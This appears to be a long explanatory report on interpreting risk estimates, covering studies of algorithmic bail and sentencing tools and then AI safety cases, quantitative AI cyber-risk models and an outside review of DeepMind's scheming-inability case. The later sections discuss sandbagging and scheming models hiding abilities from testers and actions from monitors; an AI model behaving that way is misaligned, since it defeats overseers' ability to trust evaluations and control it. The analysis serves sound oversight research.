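*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, gives an example of the shift in its summary. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The printout made no detectable difference to new arrests, which occurred in 28% of cases with it and 27% without it, or to missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

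Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Cash bail may also rarely change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a perfect tool could have lowered the rate of new arrests by at most about five percentage points. A realistic tool would have achieved much less, and the trial could easily have missed so small a benefit.

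The second explanation points to a limit of every risk score. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that a score estimates what a person will do if the judge does not intervene, but not whether intervening would help. Suppose one defendant has a 60% risk that cash bail would leave at 60%, and another has a 20% risk that it would cut to 5%. The score ranks the first defendant higher for cash bail, although cash bail would lower only the second defendant's risk.

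They also report a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool. In the published table, which covers 9,855 first arrests, judges who had not seen the PSA's recommendation imposed cash bail in about 80% of the cases where it recommended release without cash bail, and judges who had seen it did so in about 72%. Showing judges the recommendation raised the share of all defendants released without cash bail from about 18% to 24%, a larger effect than in Dane County.

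### Whether the formula would have done better alone

These decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can see what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve part of this problem with the random assignment. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. The number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond is unknown, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. If the judge gave signature bonds to 600 such people in one group and 590 in the other, the second group must have had about ten more cases of unnecessary cash bail, although nobody can identify them. Using this method, they found that the printout did not significantly change the number of unnecessary cash bails or the number of people who reoffended on a signature bond.

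No group in the trial let the formula decide alone, so its results are less certain. Outcomes are missing mainly for the 7% to 9% of cases in which the formula would have released someone the judge did not. The researchers compared the formula with the judge under two assumptions, that these people would have behaved as well as possible or as badly as possible. Under both, the formula would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, and the researchers found no clear difference in how many offenders it would have missed.

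That finding should be read with caution because the formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%, and a system that imposes more cash bail will usually impose more of it unnecessarily. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better than the formula only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent offences, the threshold was 0.35. Below those thresholds the comparison was unclear, and the formula did not clearly do better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The county could also have changed the recommendations by moving its cutoffs, without changing any scores.

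Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, and asked it to choose. It too was harsher than the judge. Current models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how one of them would do.

### The few judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion, that most judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

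Their method separates a judge's skill from a judge's leniency. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of those released miss a court date or are arrested again. The fair comparison is with an algorithm that also releases 80%, choosing the people with the lowest risk scores. If fewer than 17% of the people it chose would miss court or be arrested again, the judge is picking the wrong people to release, regardless of how many the judge thinks should be released.

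Here too, judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers could not observe how all of them would have behaved. They relied on the shift system, which assigned similar defendants to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose that among the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores, a judge who releases 85% sees a misconduct rate of 13%, and a judge who releases 95% sees a rate of 14%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone in the group gives an estimated rate of 14.5% for the algorithm, compared with 17% for the judge in the example.

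Judges' actual decisions produced a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's at the same release rates. Of the 62 judges, about 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other six or so did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, in similar cases, and used the information on its list in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges put too much weight on facts such as an out-of-state address, which did little to predict risk, and too little on warnings from pretrial officers. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk people. In a survey, they gave more importance to race and other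 demographic facts, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money. The stronger judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The weaker judges may have been pursuing other goals, although the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. Sentencing judges may also consider punishment and deterrence, so the method would not transfer easily to them. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify who belonged to the 10%, so a court could not use this study to decide which judges to trust with overrides.

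The Dane County result is compatible with this one. The Dane County researchers compared the judge with the formula at the formula's own, harsher cutoff, while this study held the release rate fixed. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still give worse advice if its designers set the cutoff badly.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

Kentucky gave bail judges risk levels before it gave them recommendations, so the effects of the two can be studied separately. Its tool classed 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. A court employee told the judge the level by phone, but not the points. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the recommendation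 by saying a few words.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases that the new recommendation covered with high-risk cases that it did not. In the covered cases, the share of decisions to set no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 30%.

Some of that increase came from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges had already done so, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. Albright's slides on the study show that leniency jumped by 6.7 percentage points at that boundary before the law and by 8.3 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 81% of cases (6.7 ÷ 8.3). After this correction, the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30%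 to 40% for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

The recommendation gave judges almost no new information, since it followed directly from a level they could already see. Albright's explanation is that it reduced the blame judges faced for mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation and shift some of the blame to whoever designed it. Judges also became more lenient by about 15 percentage points in misdemeanour cases with no risk factors, where they could have learned almost nothing from the level.

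The cover may have come more from the legislature than from the algorithm, though, because a judge who followed the recommendation could cite a statute. A county that prints the same advice at the bottom of a form might get a smaller response, as Dane County did. Even in Kentucky, judges often disagreed with the recommendation. The law recommended non-financial bail in about 90% of cases, but fewer than half of defendants received it.

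### Differences between judges, and fading use

Average effects hide large differences between judges. The RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the tool often put more weight on criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Judges' age, previous job and area helped predict whether they followed the tool, but the data did not explain half of the variation.

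The judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges. This supports the view that strict judges detain many people for no gain in safety. It doesn't show that strict judges who started following the tool could release more people without increasing recidivism, although Anwar and colleagues expect that they could.

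Judges may decide consistently, much as a formula would, even without a risk score. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that small formulas can describe most bail decisions in misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, but that judges sometimes treat similar defendants substantially differently.

Some effects of risk scores faded quickly. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced its tool overnight. Bonds that required no money became 6.5% more common and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. Virginia gave sentencing judges risk scores for some felonies. Higher scores led to longer sentences at first, but judges used the scores less over time. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of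 college admissions that summarises the Virginia research, adds that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates.

The effect of risk scores on judges does not always fade. The mid-Atlantic city had used a tool since the mid-2000s, and judges there were still responding to it a decade later. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the point where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The Kentucky findings are also consistent with each other, because a judge who sets no money bail for someone who would have paid it changes the bail decision but not the number of people in jail.

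These results give little support to the fear that judges will simply defer to a machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reach the same conclusion and describe the effects on real decisions as modest at most. That may understate the effect in places like Kentucky, where the state told judges what to do with the score.

### Whether scores change what people care about

A score can affect a decision without changing anyone's estimate of risk. Suppose a judge believes a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court, but would normally release them because they have a job and children. If a form shows the 40% but not the job or children, the judge might choose detention.

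In a 2019 experiment by the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen, lay people who saw an algorithm's prediction made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. Their 2021 experiment, with 2,140 participants, measured predictions of risk separately from decisions. In bail cases, the score made people respond more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention. In decisions about government loans, the score made people more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

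The participants were not judges, and their decisions affected nobody, but the experiments suggest one reason why better predictions may not lead to better decisions. In another lab study, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Scores may therefore influence what people do about a risk more than how large they think it is.

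### Race and fairness

Researchers have measured fairness in ways that answer different questions. Some compare the decisions judges make with and without a risk assessment tool, and others compare judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations.

| Place | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County (Griffin and colleagues) | Cases with and without the printout | No change in racial disparities |
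| Kentucky (Albright) | Judges' decisions and the recommendations | White defendants received lenient bail 9.3 points more often than Black defendants; the gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had always followed the tool |
| RAND's study (Anwar and colleagues) | Judges who follow the tool more or less often | Smaller disparities in detention among those who follow it more |
| Virginia (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) | Departures from the tool in sentencing | Departures associated with longer sentences for Black defendants |

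In the last three, judges' departures from the tool account for at least part of the gap. In Kentucky, some of the gap came from differences between judges rather than within one judge's cases. Judges whose caseloads had ten percentage points more Black defendants responded 3.8 points less to the recommendation, and Albright could not explain this by the judge's race, experience or electoral competition, or by local crime rates.

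But a tool can still treat defendants unequally even if it does so less than judges do. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* reports that an algorithm tested on New York City data, without race or ethnicity as inputs, recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. A simpler model, similar to a common pretrial tool, had a similar gap. Following such a tool more closely could therefore narrow the racial gap in judges' decisions without closing it.

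Tests of fairness can also conflict. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in one group will face a new arrest, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool flags 600 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and half of those flagged in each group do face a new arrest. The tool therefore treats the groups alike by a common standard called predictive parity. But it wrongly flags 300 of the 600 people in the first group who will not be arrested (50%) and 150 of the 800 in the second (19%). An imperfect tool cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates except in unusual cases, such as when the groups have the same underlying rate of new arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most validation research uses predictive parity, so a finding that a tool is fair may not show whether one group is wrongly flagged more often.

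### *Loomis* and its warnings

Wisconsin's supreme court considered some of these problems in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him high risk. He argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret, and that using it meant judging him by the behaviour of a group.

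The court upheld the sentence. It said judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that it can't be the determining factor. It also required each presentence report that contains a score to warn the judge that the company treats the formula as a trade secret, that the tool compares defendants with a national sample that nobody had yet checked against Wisconsin's population, that some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should, and that its owners need to keep updating it.

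These warnings probably do little to improve sentences, because they tell a judge that the score may be wrong but not in which direction or by how much. A judge who reads that a tool may overrate minority offenders can't tell whether a particular score of 8 should be a 7 or a 4. Telling the judge how often people with that score reoffended in Wisconsin would be more useful, and it would also replace the warning about the national sample.

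The evidence from bail hearings also suggests that excessive deference, which the warnings are meant to prevent, is uncommon. Many judges depart from recommendations, often without improving on them, and a general warning could encourage bad overrides along with good ones. A warning might still matter where judges use a score to avoid blame, as Albright thinks they did in Kentucky, because a judge can't easily blame a tool after signing a page about its faults. The Dane County and Kentucky studies can't settle whether warnings help, since both concern bail and neither varied the warnings.

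### Juries and predictions of sexual reoffending

Juries rarely see risk scores, because most American jurors decide guilt, not sentences. The main exception is the civil commitment trial. When a person convicted of a sexual offence nears the end of a prison term, some states can ask a court to confine that person further as a "sexually violent predator", and a jury may decide whether the person is dangerous enough. Experts on both sides often score the person with the same points-based tool, called an actuarial instrument.

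The two experts may disagree even when they have the same file. In a 2013 experiment, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. When a jury hears a high score from one side and a low score from the other, part of the difference may therefore come from which side hired each expert. Unlike two DNA programs, though, the experts have used a checklist, so a lawyer can ask each of them to justify the points item by item.

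Turner and colleagues (2015) surveyed people who had served on juries in such trials. The jurors reported that the scores mattered to them, but that other factors mattered more. This fits the experiments in which people gave likelihood ratios too little weight, although people are not always good judges of what persuaded them. Giving the scores less weight may also be reasonable, because a score is only a group rate, and the jury has to decide whether one person meets a legal standard that may not name a percentage.

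The wording of a risk score also affects decisions. In a 2011 experiment by Scurich and John, participants decided whether to commit someone based on an actuarial risk estimate. They generally chose commitment when the estimate was presented as a 26% probability of violence and release when it was presented as the equivalent 74% probability of no violence. The effect was strongest for moderate risks, where the decision is hardest.

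A category such as "high risk" can hide this choice of wording because it leaves out both percentages. An expert can avoid favouring one side by giving both numbers as counts, such as "of 100 people with this score, 26 later committed a violent act and 74 did not." The expert should also say who those 100 people were, how long the researchers followed them, and how often people with other scores committed violent acts. If the category has a cutoff, the jury needs to know who chose it.

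## Reading a contested risk estimate in an AI safety case

A risk score draws on records of what people in the past went on to do. A developer that wants to release a new AI system has no comparable records of past catastrophes, so it has to argue that the system is unlikely to cause one. It may set out that argument in a safety case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that its model can't help a novice build a biological weapon, and cite as evidence the model's poor scores on tests of laboratory skill. The argument would explain why a model with those scores would be little help in a real laboratory. Outsiders with access to the model can rerun the tests, so the argument is often harder to settle than the evidence.

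Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, whose parts behave predictably. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

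### Where the probabilities come from

Many safety cases contain no probabilities. When a developer includes one, it is usually based on test results, such as the share of hacking tasks that an AI model solved. Solving 10 of 40 tasks doesn't mean there is a 25% risk of harm. To get from the score to a risk, someone has to describe who would use the AI model, what they would target and what defences they would face. This description is called a scenario model, and each step in it needs a number. Modellers take some of the numbers from historical records and get the rest by asking experts or, more recently, by asking language models to answer as experts would.

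In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) show how these sources fit together and try their six-step method on cyberattacks. They work at or with SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack produced 560 possibilities, too many to model, so the team chose nine that were plausible and varied. The second step is to split each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The team splits the chance of success again by stage of attack, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there.

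In the third step, the team uses incident reports and case studies to estimate every factor for a world without AI, and a specialist reviews the figures. To test one reviewer, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. The test is good evidence that the reviewer was paying attention, but it can't reveal a mistake that the whole profession shares.

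The fourth step is to choose benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, and rank their tasks by difficulty. In the fifth, experts connect those tasks to the scenario. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group is to succeed at one stage of an attack if it has a model that can reliably solve a certain task but usually fails at anything harder. Each expert gives a best guess, a low value, a high value and their confidence that the truth lies between the low and high values. The experts discuss their answers and may revise them.

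In the last step, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the yearly damage. It repeats this many times. The team can use the range of results to make statements such as "there is a 10% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion".

The following invented figures show the basic arithmetic:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
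| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attacks per group each year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage each year | $20 million | $86.4 million |

No factor rose by more than 60%, but the total more than quadrupled. Errors multiply in the same way. If an expert overestimates each of the four factors by 30%, the total will be nearly three times the correct value.

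### What the experts and the language models answered

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario. They differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, which can't go above 100%.

Language models then estimated the same factors. Their probabilities were close to the experts', but their quantities were often much lower, and so was the total risk they predicted. The gap grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so the estimates differed most for the most capable AI systems. The language models' estimates also expressed less uncertainty.

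Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The SaferAI team found that its language model gave similar answers when it worked from two cyber benchmarks, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The five simulated experts were the same model given five job descriptions, so their agreement adds little evidence that the estimates are accurate.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk, but the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. One reason for caution is that the calculation covers only the listed paths to harm. Modellers can add a "leak" term for causes that nobody thought of, but the team set it to zero for simplicity. When an attacker has several alternative routes, omitting any of them can only lower the estimate.

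The calculation also assumes that the benchmark scores reflect what a model can do. A model may score too low because the testers did not try hard enough to bring out its abilities, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other factor. So the largest uncertainty may lie outside the range the method reports.

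### No known answers, and an interested author

Laboratories can test DNA software on samples from known people, but nobody can test an estimate of catastrophic AI risk this way. It would take about 30,000 years of comparable operation without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000.

Researchers can still check the parts of a scenario model that concern common events. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI systems can solve every task in a benchmark called BountyBench, each criminal group will launch many more attacks in which it locks a victim's files and threatens to publish them. The predicted increase is large enough for security companies to notice, so if it doesn't appear, something in the model is wrong. Even a correct prediction would provide little evidence about rare disasters, though, and Murray and colleagues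 admit that their method probably underestimates total damage when a few extreme events cause most of it.

The developer also has more control over the outcome than a DNA company does. Cybergenetics had a commercial interest in TrueAllele's reputation, but a judge decided whether a jury could hear the software's figure. An AI developer may calculate the risk, choose the risk threshold and decide whether to release the system.

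Outside assessors can reduce this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. This improves on self-assessment, although OpenAI set up the arrangement and hosts the assessors.

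### Per use or per year

A probability always refers to some event, and the choice of event can change the figure enormously. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, contrast the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that at least one interaction does so in a year. If each of *n* interactions has the same independent chance *p* of causing the harm, the yearly chance is

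1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to *n* × *p* when that product is small.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 trillion per conversation, and the system handles 100 million conversations a day, or 36.5 billion a year. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 2,700. The per-conversation figure sounds negligible, but the yearly risk would be almost four times a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

This calculation is reasonable if the danger comes from many unconnected users who might each misuse the system, but not if it comes from a single hidden flaw. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe within a year of heavy use, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000 whether the model handles 10 billion conversations or 100 billion. Dividing that risk by the number of conversations gives a tiny figure with no practical meaning.

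A yearly figure for one system can also mislead. If ten developers each run five systems, and each system has an independent yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5% a year and 5% over a decade.

Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation gives the most convenient answer. They note that a company could also collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. They recommend asking for estimates under several definitions. A lay adjudicator should at least check that the estimate and the threshold refer to the same event over the same period.

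### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a developer estimates a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000, against a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The estimate appears to leave a tenfold margin, but it is right only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for model error:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

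X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it isn't. The developer's estimate is only P(X | A). If there is a 5% chance that the argument fails, and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe when it does, the total is

0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0000095 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.00051

The total is about 1 in 2,000, five times the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the developer improved its model and cut its own estimate to 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 2,000, just as laboratory error limits the strength of DNA evidence however large the reported ratio is.

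Ord and colleagues developed the formula partly in response to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is nearly that reliable, so such a figure mostly reflects confidence in the argument.

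An earlier analysis put the risk from one collider, the RHIC in the United States, below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in it. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, more than a million times the reported risk. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to observe it.

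Those researchers corrected the flaw and still found a tiny risk. An argument can therefore fail while its conclusion is true, and the formula allows for this by including the risk when the argument fails. But sometimes the failure matters. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists left the decay of one kind of lithium out of their calculations. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

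### Whether the added inputs are guesses too

The 5% and the 1% are guesses, and a developer could fairly object to replacing its detailed estimate with a total that depends almost entirely on them. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody is likely to get accurate values, but reply that even crude ones can change the conclusion. Leaving them out is a worse guess, because it assumes either that the argument can't fail or that its failure wouldn't change the risk.

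*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough inputs in general. The probabilities used in risk management come from expert judgement and are often imprecise and disputed. Decision-makers have nothing better to use, and they can't avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice.

This shows that using guesses is legitimate. It doesn't show that these particular guesses are right, so it helps to see how the total changes with them. The developer's own estimate stays at 1 in 100,000 throughout:

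| Chance that the argument fails | Total if the risk is then 0.1% | Total if the risk is then 1% | Total if the risk is then 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 990 |
| 5% | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 20% | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |

Only two of the nine totals are below 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1% when the argument fails, the developer would need to show that the argument's chance of failing is below about 0.9% to get under that threshold. If the argument has a 5% chance of failing, the developer would need to show that the risk when it fails is below about 0.18%. The two sides can argue about these specific claims.

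Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often arguments fail. They cited an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Arguments about new AI systems are probably less reliable than the average published paper, because the field is young and has few settled methods. To estimate the risk if the argument fails, a reader can look at what other protections would remain. For example, if a developer is wrong that its model can't help attackers, the risk depends on how many attackers would try to use it and whether monitoring would catch them.

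Someone might still doubt the whole approach. Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to their own paper and find that, for a reported risk of 1 in a billion, even 90% doubt about their method leaves the estimate about 100 times higher than the original. In the developer's case, however, the same doubt gives the adjusted figure a weight of only 10% and produces a total of about 1 in 17,000, which is below the threshold. The total crosses the threshold once that weight reaches about 18%, and a reader who thinks the adjustment is at all reasonable will probably give it more than that.

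Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. This answer doesn't settle the concern about AI, because people have described plausible mechanisms for AI catastrophes. But delaying an AI system can also lead to deaths, for example by delaying medical research, and the formula does not account for them.

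### Adding a second argument

A developer can bring the total down by adding an independent argument. Suppose it argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and also that its monitoring would stop any attempt to use it. If each argument has a 5% chance of failing independently, both fail 0.25% of the time, and the total falls to about 1 in 29,000. The main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider combined separate arguments in this way, covering whether black holes would evaporate, whether stable ones could be harmless in nature but dangerous in a collider, and how slowly they would grow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection for AI, including alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

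A second argument helps less if it shares faults with the first, as is also true when two DNA programs agree. If there is also a 1% chance that a single problem defeats both arguments, the total rises again to about 1 in 7,400, above the threshold. Sandbagging could be such a problem, because a model that can hide its abilities from testers may also be able to hide its actions from monitors.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

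In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines that argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind.

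DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances such as whether it is being tested, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

The reviewers disputed the requirement for exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported it by saying that ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from causing severe harm. Nobody was hiding anything when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, or in 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

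CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss fell short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Neither incident was sabotage, but CrowdStrike shows that someone with the right access can do enormous damage with one change that passes the usual checks. A scheming model with similar access might therefore need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

The reviewers also judged how strongly the test results supported each claim by asking whether those results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, the same comparison as in a likelihood ratio. They found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's stealth tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use.

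One reason is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. Suppose a model without the ability would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 5% of the time. Failure then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of inability. If a capable model would deliberately fail 20% of the time, and fail 5% of the remaining time, its chance of failing is 24% and the ratio drops to about 4.

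DeepMind had itself listed several ways its argument might fail, but said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers found that it had neither estimated the size of these remaining doubts nor explained why they were acceptable. In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, DeepMind had not given the probability that its argument was unsound or the risk if it was.

Barrett and colleagues judged the document by the standard for a decision to release a system, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or published it as research. They also credited DeepMind with being unusually open about its reasoning, which made their review possible.

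One recommendation for avoiding bias is that future reviewers estimate the residual risk, and decide which parts of the argument are weakest, before reading the developer's own view. The advice comes from experience rather than an experiment, but it fits the finding that forensic psychologists tended to score offenders higher when they believed the prosecution had hired them. A board member can follow it by writing down a rough figure first, then asking the developer to explain any large difference.

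### How few developers state a threshold in numbers

The worked example assumed a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, but a reader of a real safety case may have no such figure. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' published policies for managing severe risks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

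None of the twelve companies stated a risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some quantified only the harm. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI to thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company stated what probability of such harm would make it stop. US aviation guidance, by comparison, limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

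Most frameworks set capability thresholds and require certain safeguards when a model passes them. These thresholds are easier to check than a probability of catastrophe, but they don't show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, one more may add little risk. But each company can reason this way while the total risk keeps growing.

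These scores deserve some caution. Most of Stelling's team, like Murray's, worked at SaferAI, which favours numerical thresholds and had helped write one of the twelve frameworks. The team judged published commitments, so a company with good internal practice and a vague document would score badly. It also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Readers can still easily verify from the documents that numerical tolerances are absent.

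### The case for words instead of numbers

Some specialists would rather leave the numbers out. Barrett and colleagues rated evidence in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They said that probabilities would be highly subjective, and that the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. They also said that the test results overlapped, so multiplying them as if they were independent would have exaggerated their strength.

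Multiplying probabilities can also make a sound argument look weak. If a safety case depends on 20 claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the result is only a 36% chance that all are true. This assumes the claims are independent, which they rarely are, and some may not matter much, but correcting for these problems requires more guesses. Board members might also treat a risk of 1 in 100,000 much like one of 1 in a million, since mock jurors hardly distinguished between very large DNA ratios.

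Murray and colleagues reply that predictions made in words are hard to prove wrong. Someone who predicts a "significant" increase in damage from cyberattacks can defend the prediction after almost any outcome, unlike someone who predicts a tenfold increase. Words can also hide disagreement, as when two reviewers both call a risk low but one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million.

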